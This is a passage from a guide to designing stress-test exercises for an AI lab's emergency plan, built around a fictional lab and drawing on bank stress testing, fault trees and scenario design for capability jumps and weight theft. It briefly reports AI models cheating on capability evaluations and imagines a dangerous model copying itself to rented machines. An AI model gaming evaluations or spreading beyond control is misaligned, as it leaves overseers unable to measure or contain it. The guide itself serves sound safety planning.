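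All of this depends on data about how the factors behave, and data on disasters are scarce. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) describes a method for generating scenarios worse than any on record by enlarging past observations unevenly. With a stretching factor *k*, a risk factor of size *z* becomes *z* × *k*^*a*, where *a* = log(1 + *z*) / log(1 + the largest factor in that observation).

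If a past incident has sizes 3 for capability and 1 for delay, and *k* = 2, capability doubles to 6 while delay rises only to about 1.4. An incident that was mainly about delay would grow mainly in delay. The method thus makes scenarios more severe while keeping the combinations most likely to cause large losses. When Deo tested it on two simulated financial networks, the method reproduced the pattern of severe losses even in settings where other generators produced no severe cases.

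The method assumes that the largest disasters arise from the same tendencies already visible in the data. That may be reasonable for bank losses, but it is risky for AI, because a model copying itself to rented machines differs from a slow response in kind, not just in size.

### When nobody knows the numbers

The main objection to using this mathematics in AI policy is that nobody has reliable covariances or a reliable *loss function*, a rule that turns a scenario into an amount of harm. The correlation of 0.5 at Northmoor is invented. If the managers had measured it from ten past incidents, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86, and the chance that *x* + *y* reaches 3 could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 6 percent. The incidents would also involve older models and staff who may have left.

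Even in finance, the numbers are unreliable. Traccucci and colleagues concede that correlations from ordinary times may not hold in a crisis, and suggest stressing the correlations as well. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) shows how to do this by searching a plausible range of correlations for the worst ones. The ECB found that some banks' models projected falling loan losses when losses should have risen. In *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, published in Central Banking, an academic argues that only a market could price insurance against a geopolitical event, and that no such market exists. The cost of a day of attacks with a dangerous model is at least as hard to estimate.

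This seems to rule out quoting a probability of failure or claiming to have found the single most plausible scenario for a lab. But in Northmoor's example, the most plausible failure stays at *x* = *y* = 1.5 whatever the correlation, unless the two factors are perfectly correlated (when it is the only possible failure) or perfectly opposed (when no failure is possible). Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the chance of failure from about 4.2 percent to 0.13 percent, but the designer would still run the same combination.

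That depends on the two factors having comparable scales, so the designer needs to know whether 70 points of growth would be as surprising as a 16-hour delay. Staff can judge which would be more surprising without assigning a probability to either, much as the climate experts compared pairs of emission ranges.

The advice about unshocked factors also still applies in a weaker form. Nobody at Northmoor can say how many extra hours the staff would need to respond to a jump in capability, but they can agree that the response would get slower. So an exercise in which the model suddenly becomes far more capable and everybody works at the normal speed is too easy.

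A reverse test also gives a rough check on the designer's understanding. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the three points, and ECB Banking Supervision concluded that such a bank may be unusually safe or its models may not respond enough to bad news. If Northmoor's managers can make their plan fail on paper only by combining a theft, a mass resignation and a war in the same week, it is more likely that they have assumed every step will work than that the plan is very good.

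### Running the plan through simulated futures

*Scenario discovery* does not require covariances. Robert Lempert, David Groves and colleagues at RAND developed it for long-range planning and applied it early on to water supply in California. Analysts write a computer model of the plan and its surroundings, and choose a range for each uncertain factor. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of values from across those ranges and mark the runs in which it fails. An algorithm then searches for a short description of the conditions in which the plan fails, usually limits on two or three factors.

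A description of when the plan fails needs both high *coverage*, the share of all failures that fit it, and high *density*, the share of the futures fitting it that are failures. Improving one tends to worsen the other.

Suppose Northmoor simulates 900 futures, spread evenly over values of *x* and *y* from 0 to 3, with the same failure line as before. The plan fails in about 450 of them.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
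|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and delay both above 1.5 | 225 | 225 | 50% | 100% |
| Growth and delay both above 1 | 400 | 350 | 78% | 88% |

The broader description misses fewer failures but includes 50 futures in which the plan works. Either description would lead the designer to a combination of moderate shocks, even though the calculation included no correlation. With only two factors, anyone could draw this on paper, so the method becomes worthwhile when there are eight or ten.

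Under the earlier assumptions, the plan had about a 4 percent chance of failing. It failed in a much larger share of the futures, 50 percent (450 futures), because the analyst spread them evenly to explore the ranges, and most of those with large values are very unlikely.

Scenario discovery still needs a model to determine when the plan fails, so it only partly answers the objection. Northmoor could model its own response fairly well, with a spreadsheet of how many hours pass before someone reads a warning, reaches the safety officer and switches off the servers. But it would mostly have to guess what the attackers do in those hours.

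Guillaume (2015) describes a related approach in which analysts sort modelled futures by the answer to a set question in each one and by whether people find them plausible. For Northmoor, the question could be "Do the attacks stop within a day?" The analysts look for plausible futures that support each possible answer. As they learn, they may redraw the boundaries between answers and between plausible and implausible futures. This reflects how people work, but managers could also use it to reclassify an embarrassing failure as implausible. The designer should record every boundary change and who asked for it.

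### A fault tree for Northmoor

Working backwards from a failure doesn't by itself stop people from choosing the most familiar cause, such as one in the news. Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reported that some banks in the ECB's test focused mainly on tariffs, a year after the United States had suddenly announced new ones. Only about a quarter of the banks explicitly mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. The ECB had asked each bank for the crisis most relevant to it, not the most likely one, so tariffs may have been a fair answer for a bank that lends to exporters.

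A *fault tree* makes this harder, because the designer has to break the failure into its logical parts before telling any story. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. They put the failure at the top and work down by asking what would be enough to cause it. An AND means that all of the events below must happen, and an OR means that any one will do. Northmoor's tree looks like this, with the matching shock from the earlier list in brackets:

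**The attacks are still going on 24 hours after the first warning.** This takes both of the following (AND):

- Northmoor's tests missed the danger, so the model was on sale (S1).
- Northmoor's response does not stop the attacks in time, for any one of these reasons (OR):
  - The warning sits unread in the customer-support inbox (no shock on the list).
  - The safety officer AND her first deputy AND her second deputy are all out of reach (S3).
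  - A government order has taken the decision out of their hands (S6).
  - No engineer on duty is able to switch off every server (no shock on the list).
  - Somebody outside Northmoor has a copy of the weights (S2).
  - The attackers can switch to a rival's equally capable model (S5).
  - Programs that the model has already written keep running elsewhere (S1).

The designer can now read off the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the failure. Remove any event from such a combination and the rest are no longer enough. With a letter for each event, the tree is

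Failure = T and [W or (O and D₁ and D₂) or G or E or C or R or P]

where T stands for the missed danger and the other letters follow the order of the list. Multiplying out the brackets gives six combinations of two events (T with W, G, E, C, R or P) and one of four (T, O, D₁ and D₂). None of this takes a probability or a covariance, and harm comes in only through the definition of failure.

Every combination includes T. A theft of weights causes this failure only if the stolen model is dangerous, so an exercise that imposed S2 on a harmless model would be too easy a test of the plan. The coverage table could not show this because it treated the shocks one at a time. In the exercises on theft and on a rival's release, the designer should assume from the start that Northmoor's tests have already missed something.

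The reverse test was meant to find problems like the unread warning and the engineer without access, neither of which came up in the meeting, the grid or the six assumptions. Northmoor's plan names the people who can order a withdrawal, but not who reads the first message or who carries out the order. The designer can check both on an ordinary night by sending a test warning to the support address and asking the engineer on duty to show how they would switch everything off. If either check fails, Northmoor should fix the problem before it spends a day on an exercise. If both succeed, it may still be worth finding out whether they would succeed on a public holiday.

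The combination with four events may be more likely than the number of events suggests, because one cause can produce several of them. Suppose each of the three decision-makers is out of reach on 10 percent of nights, independently of the others. All three would then be out of reach on 0.1 percent of nights (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they go on the same week-long company retreat once a year, in a valley with no phone signal, the figure rises to about 2 percent. Engineers call a shared event like the retreat a *common cause*. For each combination, the designer should ask whether one event could cause several of its parts, as a rival's job offers to all three would. An attacker might also arrange the whole combination on purpose, in which case multiplying the odds makes no sense.

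S4, the repeal of the reporting law, does not appear in the tree because this definition of failure covers only attacks that Northmoor hears about and tries to stop. S4 is still worth keeping, since a second tree could start from a different failure, in which thieves who stole Northmoor's weights use the same method on another lab that never received a warning. The repeal would appear there as one possible reason nobody warned the other lab. Other possible reasons are that the law is still in force but the report is waiting in a government office, or that nobody at Northmoor knows whom to call at the other lab.

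## Setting severity, speed and combinations

Northmoor's designer has four shocks to run: a capability jump (S1), stolen weights (S2), a rival's release (S5) and a government order (S6). Each can be mild or ruinous. For example, staff might notice a theft while the thieves are still copying, or three weeks later. If the designer leaves such details until the week of the exercise, the people being tested will have views on them. The head of security says her team could never miss a theft for three weeks and asks the designer to change the delay to one day. She may be right, but nobody is likely to ask for a harsher theft, so accepting such requests makes the test easier.

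Bank supervisors have the same problem. US Federal Reserve governor Barr, in his dissent *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), predicted a "one-way ratchet" once banks could comment on their stress test. They would object to whatever raised their capital requirements and ignore whatever made the test too lenient. A lab can protect itself from this by setting the severity with a written rule before anyone knows how the players will do.

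### How the Federal Reserve sets severity

The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* is a rule of this kind. It gives a range for how far each main economic variable should move in the hypothetical recession. The Fed used a draft of these ranges for its 2026 test and adopted the final version that September by six votes to one, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026).

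| | Guide | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises by 3 to 5 points, and in most cases to at least 10 percent | Rises from 4.5 to 10 percent |
| House prices | Fall by at least 25 percent relative to income, or to their 2012 low | Fall by 30 percent |
| Commercial property prices | Fall by 30 to 45 percent | Fall by 39 percent |
| Share prices | Fall by 50 percent, plus half of any rise over the past year or minus half of any fall (at most 10 points either way) | Fall by about 58 percent |

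Anyone can check most of these figures. A 5-point rise in unemployment would have brought the rate to only 9.5 percent, so the scenario went slightly further. Share prices had risen about 16 percent in a year, which gives a fall of 50 + 16/2 = 58 percent. Where the guides left a choice, the Federal Reserve picked values in or near the harshest third of the range, which for commercial property begins at a 40 percent fall in prices.

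The guides make the shock larger in good times. If share prices had already fallen 16 percent over the year, the scenario would have cut them by only another 42 percent. If unemployment had already been at 8 percent, a rise of 3 points would have been enough. The Fed does this because the results help determine how much capital banks must hold, and a test that got harsher during a recession could lead banks to lend less just when the economy needed loans.

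That reason doesn't apply to a lab, whose exercise has no effect on the economy, but a lab has other reasons to do the same. Exposure tends to build up in calm periods, as it did among the funds that copied Long-Term Capital Management. A harsh shock also looks far-fetched after a quiet year, which is when a designer most needs a rule to justify one. For S1, Northmoor could add to the jump half the number of months by which its newest model arrived ahead of the company's forecast, up to a limit of six. If the model arrived four months early, the imagined jump would grow by two months.

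The policy also lets the Fed add dangers that past recessions would not suggest. If an asset's price looks especially inflated, the Fed can include a crash in that price even though severe recessions don't usually bring one. It changes only the affected figures and explains why. Northmoor could likewise allow itself one addition a year, with a written reason. For example, if the company is about to move its weights to a new data centre, the scenario could have the theft happen during the move.

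The Fed considered setting severity by probability instead, such as the worst 5 percent or 1 percent of outcomes. It decided against this partly because people judge a recession by how high unemployment goes, not by how far unemployment is from a forecast. The probabilities also depend on which model produces them. A lab knows far less about its odds than the Fed does, so it has even more reason to set severity in measurable units.

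Fixing the headline figures isn't enough, though. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent in both the 2016 scenario (ABA Banking Journal, 2016) and the 2025 one (Delaney, *New FRB 2025 Stress Testing Scenarios*). In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose from 4.1 percent to that peak, and house prices fell by 33 percent. The 2026 test had a smaller rise in unemployment and a smaller fall in house prices, although unemployment still peaked at 10 percent.

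A test can also become easier without any change to the scenario. The Fed uses models to estimate how much banks would lose in the recession, and Barr (2026) objected in February that several changes to these models had made the test less severe. In 2025 he had estimated that three of the new models would leave banks with about $115 billion more capital on paper. The Fed held that changes to another model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

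Northmoor's control team does the job of those models when it decides what players' actions achieve. If it decides that every outside company answers the phone at once, even a severe theft becomes manageable. The rule on severity should therefore include the team's main decisions, such as how long outsiders take to respond.

### A ladder for each shock

Northmoor can borrow the Fed's method without its numbers. For each shock, the designer chooses a unit and sets three or four levels. The control team raises the level until the plan breaks, and the report gives the level reached. These are possible ladders for every shock except the theft:

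| Shock | Unit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: capability jump | Months of normal progress that arrive at once | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| S3: resignations | Share of the safety team that leaves in a week, most senior first | 5% | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| S4: reporting law repealed | Days of notice | 90 | 30 | 7 | 0 |
| S5: rival's release | Days of notice | 60 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
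| S6: government order | Hours allowed for removing the safeguard | 168 | 72 | 24 | 4 |

In a safety team of 20, the first level of S3 removes the safety officer, and the second removes both deputies as well. Levels aren't comparable between rows. A plan that survives level 3 of S5 but only level 1 of S1 may still be better prepared for the jump in S1 than for S5, depending on how the designer spaced the levels.

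Severity has to be measured in a unit that matters to the plan. The Federal Reserve sorts ten American recessions since 1957 into mild, moderate and severe, by how far output fell and unemployment rose during each one. If the months after each recession are also counted, unemployment rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points in both the mild and the moderate groups. A severity scale based on that figure alone would have given its two lowest levels the same value.

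S2 is measured by the time from the start of copying until somebody warns Northmoor. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the thieves copy 25 gigabytes an hour, slowly enough to avoid attention. Copying takes 40 hours and setup another 12, so they have a running model after 52 hours. Every level assumes that Northmoor's tests missed how dangerous the model is, since stealing a harmless model would not make the plan fail. The plan passes a level if no attacker is using the model 24 hours after the warning.

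| Level | Time until the warning | What the thieves have by then | What the staff must do within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | A tenth of the file, which they can't run | Cut the connection |
| 2 | 48 hours | The whole file on one rented machine, four hours from running | Get the hosting company to switch the machine off |
| 3 | 1 week | A model that has been attacking companies for almost five days, from machines at three hosting companies | Find all the machines and get all three companies to act |
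| 4 | 3 weeks | Buyers, who run copies of their own | Limit the damage, because nobody can stop every copy in a day |

Northmoor's first tabletop exercise used level 4, so the managers never learned how much sooner they would have had to notice the theft.

Suppose they now pass level 1, but at level 2 they can't find anyone at the hosting company willing to act, and the machine stays on for 31 hours after the warning. The report can then state that the plan worked when the warning came after 4 hours and failed when it came after 48. The limit is probably near 40 hours, when the thieves complete the file. So Northmoor can either try to notice thefts sooner or agree on emergency contacts with hosting companies. It can test its detection without another exercise by copying a dummy file out of the building at 25 gigabytes an hour and timing how long it takes somebody to notice.

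Raising severity one level at a time gives players practice, so a team that fails at level 3 might have failed at a lower level without it. Starting at level 2, then moving down if the plan fails and up if it holds, reduces this effect and saves time.

### Speed, duration and warning

A shock's size doesn't determine how fast it arrives, how long it lasts or how much warning people get. In its bank stress tests, the Fed sets the size and timing of each change separately. In its guides, share prices reach their lowest point after three or four quarters, with most of the fall in the first, while unemployment peaks after six to eight. Banks with large trading businesses also face a *market shock*, in which price moves that might normally take three months happen immediately.

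A shock's duration can matter as much as its size. In 2020, American unemployment rose by 9.4 points, far more than the 5.5 points in the 2026 scenario, but that recession lasted two quarters, while unemployment in the scenario keeps rising for seven. Northmoor's staff might cope well with a government order that lasts a weekend. If it lasted six months, they would have to decide whether to keep selling a model without its safeguard, and some might resign.

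A slow shock can also be harder to handle than a fast one. If half the safety team left in one week, Northmoor's managers would call an emergency meeting. If one person left each month, they might never call one, because no single departure would seem important enough.

The designer can base the shock's speed on how long the response takes. For market shocks, the Fed bases the size of each price move on how long banks would need to sell or hedge their holdings in a crisis, which it puts at four weeks for shares and three months for corporate bonds. Northmoor's staff take about 10 hours to stop an attack. Thirty days' warning would hardly test them, and five minutes would leave no time to act, so about 6 to 12 hours would reveal the most. The designer should change only one of these settings between runs, or it will be hard to tell which one made the plan fail.

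### When to combine shocks

Two moderate shocks can be a more plausible route to failure than one extreme shock, as the example of growth and delay showed. But many pairs aren't worth running. Before combining two shocks, the designer should be able to explain in a sentence how one makes the other more likely, or how both strain the same people. A theft (S2) and a government order (S6) pass this test. Officials who hear that criminals have a dangerous model may well intervene, and an order not to report anything would stop Northmoor from warning other labs.

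A capability jump (S1) and an unrelated order on the same morning would mostly cause confusion. If the players overlooked the new capability, nobody could tell whether the test schedule was at fault or calls with lawyers had distracted them. Such coincidences do happen, but if the exercise lasts only one day, the time is better spent on something else.

Some shocks partly cancel each other. The Federal Reserve warns that a bank can gain from a larger market move if it has hedged against that risk. Similarly, if a rival has just released an equally capable model for anyone to download (S5), thieves gain much less from stealing Northmoor's (S2). A designer who combined the two to make the scenario harder could make the theft less serious.

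The Fed adds its market shock to the recession because a panic followed by a long slump is a familiar pattern. Under its new policy, the Fed will have two market shocks, but it will count only the one that costs each bank more rather than add them together. If two shocks have no clear connection, Northmoor could likewise run them separately and report the worse result.

Shocks that do belong together should still run alone first, each at the highest level the plan survived. Suppose the measure is how long the staff take to withdraw a dangerous model:

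| | No order | Order (S6) |
|---|---|---|
| **No theft** | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| **Theft (S2)** | 9 hours | 20 hours |

The theft alone adds 5 hours and the order alone adds 3, so together they should bring the total to 12 hours. The other 8 hours in the combined run come from the combination, perhaps because both problems needed the same lawyer and she had to deal with them one at a time. Four runs with the same players are far too few to measure this precisely, but an 8-hour gap is large enough to justify asking the players what they were waiting for. If the plan had already failed under the theft alone, the combined run would have added little information.

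### Putting a price on each level

The designer still chooses the levels in a ladder, and an outside estimate of their cost gives a rough check on that choice. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government collect such estimates for AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government shares extreme losses with private insurers. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers must calculate what they and the government would pay.

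In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider at about the same time. In an earlier case, an attack on nuclear power plants, modelled losses came to more than $240 billion. The whole program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

Northmoor could ask an insurer, or its own finance staff, to estimate the damage at each level of S2. The estimates should include harm to the companies under attack, since Northmoor's own bill might be small. Suppose the answers are $1 million, $30 million, $900 million and $1 billion. The damage grows thirtyfold between levels 2 and 3, so the designer should add a level between them, perhaps at 72 hours. Levels 3 and 4 cause almost the same damage, so one of them may be unnecessary unless they require different decisions.

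One objection is that nobody knows what an AI disaster would cost. According to EconoFact, insurers often lack reliable data on large AI-related losses, and OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as it might need. Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage would be of kinds insurers already know. That seems right for a power cut, which costs about the same whether a person or a model caused it. The reply is less convincing for disasters that set one another off, and the essay concedes that the terrorism estimates are limited by how specific each scenario is. The 2026 scenario has insurers assume that the cloud provider is back within 168 hours, so their answers don't cover the cost of a longer outage.

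The essay also argues that underwriting would give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The yearly exercise doesn't obviously do this, because insurers have to take the attack as given, and even a meteorite strike would get a very high estimate. Insurers weigh likelihood when they sell a policy, but a loss estimate only checks severity, so the designer has to judge plausibility separately.

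### If every plan would fail

If every lab fails a test, the result can't distinguish a good plan from a bad one, so managers who object that extreme shocks teach nothing because no plan could survive them have a point. A test that everyone passes has the same weakness. In June 2026 all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital despite $708 billion in hypothetical losses, as Wolak reported in *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario* (2026). Their combined capital fell by the least since the Fed reformed the test in 2020, according to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. Results like these led Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, to ask whether the tests are stressful enough. The banks may be strong, but a test at a single level of severity can't show whether they are or whether the test was too easy.

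With a ladder, two labs that both fail at level 4 can get different results, because one may have first failed at level 1 and the other at level 3. The top level can also be useful on its own. After three weeks, nobody at Northmoor can stop every copy of the model, but the staff can still warn likely victims, whether in two hours or two days, and help them close their security holes.

That only works if the players' choices can still change the outcome. Before including a level, the designer can write down a lab's best and worst possible responses and ask the control team how each would end. If both end the same way, the designer should drop the level. The designer has to check this before the exercise, because a manager whose plan has just failed at level 2 has a motive to argue that level 2 was impossible.

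## Specifying capability jumps and loss of model weights

"Six months of progress arrive at once" sets the severity of S1, but players can't respond until they know what the model can now do, who noticed and whether customers already have it. If the designer hasn't decided these details beforehand, the control team will have to invent them during the exercise.

For a capability jump, the designer chooses which ability improves, by how much, at which lab, and whether anyone notices before release. For a loss of weights, the designer chooses who holds the copy, how sure Northmoor is, how long the loss went unnoticed, and whether the weights become public.

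### Which ability jumps

The best-documented capability jump so far came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic at first limited access to about 40 organisations to give defenders a head start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that no regulator forced it to do this.

Two months later, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collected the public evidence on the model. It distinguished finding a flaw in a program from *exploit development*, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

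The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 percent above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws, so the rise may largely reflect more searching. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though other AI tools had already checked the code.

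"Hacking ability" is too vague for a specification because it covers both finding flaws and writing exploits. Many defenders can search for flaws at once, so withdrawing a model that is good at this would deprive them of a useful tool. A model that is suddenly good at writing exploits is more useful to attackers, so the case for withdrawing it is stronger. If the designer doesn't say which ability jumped, the players may spend the morning arguing about it.

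A jump in the ability to do AI research is even harder to specify, because different measures give different impressions. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1 percent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Ian Carlos Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company was merging by May. Yet in August the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). "The model now does most of the research" could refer to any of these measures, so the designer should use the one in the plan's threshold.

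The ability to automate AI research also undermines tests for all the other abilities. Chris Painter is policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He argued in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) that once AI can automate AI research, a lab can't easily limit how fast further progress comes, and so can't confidently rule out other dangers. Automated AI research would be a good shock for an exercise spread over several weeks. Northmoor's designer chooses exploit development for a one-day exercise because the damage appears within hours.

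### How large a jump can be

Northmoor measures S1 in months of normal progress, which METR's figures can turn into something more concrete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. A jump of *m* months therefore multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*m*/4.3). Suppose that Northmoor's next model would have a time horizon of 10 hours if it were on trend:

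| Level of S1 | Months ahead of trend | Time horizon | Nearest real case, in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 hours | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about 3 months ahead |
| 2 | 6 | 26 hours | Mythos Preview, about 7 months ahead |
| 3 | 12 | 69 hours | None, though the estimate for Mythos Preview runs from 3 to 13 months |
| 4 | 24 | 480 hours | None |

The match is rough, because METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work and the real cases come from Epoch AI's hacking index. Still, jumps about the size of levels 1 and 2 have already happened, and level 3 isn't far-fetched. Level 4 has no precedent, so a designer who uses it needs a separate argument that it is plausible.

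Mythos Preview had a smaller lead in general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that it gained about 8 points on Anthropic's own index in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six. The essay estimates that the new trend is 1.86 times as steep as the old one if it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep if it begins with Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends on a two-month gap between models, so it is a poor basis for a ladder.

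The "normal" rate of progress has also changed. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on the company's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic was due to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

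If the new rate of progress is about 1.9 times the old one, twelve months of progress at the old rate would take just over six months at the new one. The specification therefore has to say which period's rate counts as normal, or players can argue that the jump is only about half as large as intended.

### A new ability or an old one found late

A true jump, in which a model can do something that no earlier model could, tests different parts of the plan than a *late discovery*, in which people learn that a model had an ability all along. Players may not be able to tell the two apart in the first hour.

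After a true jump, Northmoor's previous model is still safe, so managers can withdraw the new model and put the old one back on sale. This scenario tests whether the testing schedule is fast enough and whether safeguards are ready. If Northmoor instead discovers late that a model has an ability its evaluations missed, the scenario tests whether those evaluations are accurate. Older models may have the same ability, which would leave Northmoor with no safe model to go back to. Staff would have to retest every model on sale, using methods that have just failed.

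Epoch AI's evidence on Mythos Preview is mixed. Exploit development looks like a true jump, but the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as the new model's discoveries. To that extent, the ability was already available in open models, and restricting one model could not remove it.

Late discoveries are becoming more plausible because the best models are near the limit of what the tests can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even levels 2 and 3 in the table above would be hard to tell apart with METR's tests.

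Cheating makes a model's capabilities even harder to measure. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. At the doubling rate since 2023, the lowest and highest are about 20 months of progress apart, nearly three times the lead of Mythos Preview. In November, METR's testers concluded that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

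Anthropic had something close to a late discovery this year. In February, scores were close to the maximum on most of its tests of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge this, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was so small.

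METR then reviewed the next report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this opinion 16 weeks after 15 July. A designer could copy this almost exactly by handing the players an outside report that a model on sale has "plausibly" crossed a threshold. Many plans specify what to do when a model crosses a threshold, but probably few specify what to do when it has only plausibly crossed one.

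The Mythos Preview case also suggests how tests could miss a real jump. Some of the people who doubted the jump had seen results for the earlier of two versions, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a digest of the model's documentation.

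Northmoor promises in its plan to "test every new model for eight weeks", but doesn't specify which version. If one team tests an early version while another continues training the model, it can gain a dangerous ability after the tests and before the release. The designer uses this gap for S1 because everybody at Northmoor could follow the plan exactly and still sell a dangerous model.

Withdrawing a model after release also has a precedent. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that in June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and that Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards.

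### A jump at somebody else's lab

Northmoor can hold back or withdraw its own model, but not a rival's. Every lab except Anthropic was in this position in April 2026. If a rival restricts its new model as Anthropic did, none of Northmoor's six assumptions fails, although Northmoor's managers might be tempted to shorten their tests to catch up.

The release of R1 in January 2025 disrupted other labs' plans more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a model that roughly matched the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and anyone could download the weights. R1 didn't advance the frontier much, but people were surprised by which company had caught up and how little it had spent. R1 is therefore a poor guide to the size of S1 but a good guide to S5, the rival's open release, because S5 only requires a rival to catch up.

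After DeepSeek, Painter noticed more questions about what a lab should do if it thinks the risk in the world is already high and stopping its own work would not reduce it. The original proposal for responsible scaling policies had an escape clause for this case. A lab could continue, but it had to tell the authorities that the risk was intolerably high, call for the state to intervene, and be open with its staff and the public. Northmoor's plan has no such clause, so its managers would have to write one during the exercise. The designer should watch whether they remember to include these duties along with the permission to continue.

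### When the jump is too easy to handle

In a weak version of S1, Northmoor's staff find in the second week of testing that an unreleased model scores well above the danger threshold. The managers look up the clause and hold the model back. The scenario puts no stress on the plan, because the right people get a clear result while they still have full control of the model.

To make the test harder, it is better to make the evidence slow and unclear than to make the jump enormous, since hardly any clause would apply to a model that became superintelligent overnight. METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, so if a player orders a new evaluation at ten o'clock, the control team shouldn't deliver the result at noon. The managers have to decide with the conflicting scores they already have.

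### Who has the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, sorts attackers into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. For each class, it defines a *security level*, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. The last column below is a guess at what each class of attacker would do with Northmoor's weights.

| Attacker | Who that includes | Level needed | Probable use of the weights |
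|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | SL1 | Post them online to show off |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | SL2 | Sell them quickly |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Extort Northmoor, sell them or run the model |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | SL4 | Run the model quietly |
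| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | Run it quietly and hide the theft for years |

The choice of thief therefore largely determines the other settings. A scenario would need to explain why a state's theft became public within a day, or why an amateur kept quiet for a year.

SL5 was out of reach when RAND published its report. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists, but a lab still has to meet its requirements.

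The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, notes that labs don't publicly say which security level they have reached, then gives a personal estimate. Painter says that RAND's report strongly influenced labs' policies, but these are only indirect evidence, because what a policy requires may differ from what the lab has achieved. The standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made exceptions for top state programmes and some insiders. It was probably slightly short of SL3, which covers insiders.

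A good rule, then, is for the designer to make the thief the weakest attacker that the lab's own security plan doesn't cover. The head of security will find it hard to object that the theft is impossible, because her plan doesn't rule it out. Suppose Northmoor's plan aims at SL2. RAND's definition of SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and its report calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. So Northmoor's thief can be an engineer with permission to handle the weights. The designer doesn't have to invent a break-in or specify how the engineer took them.

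### How the loss comes to light

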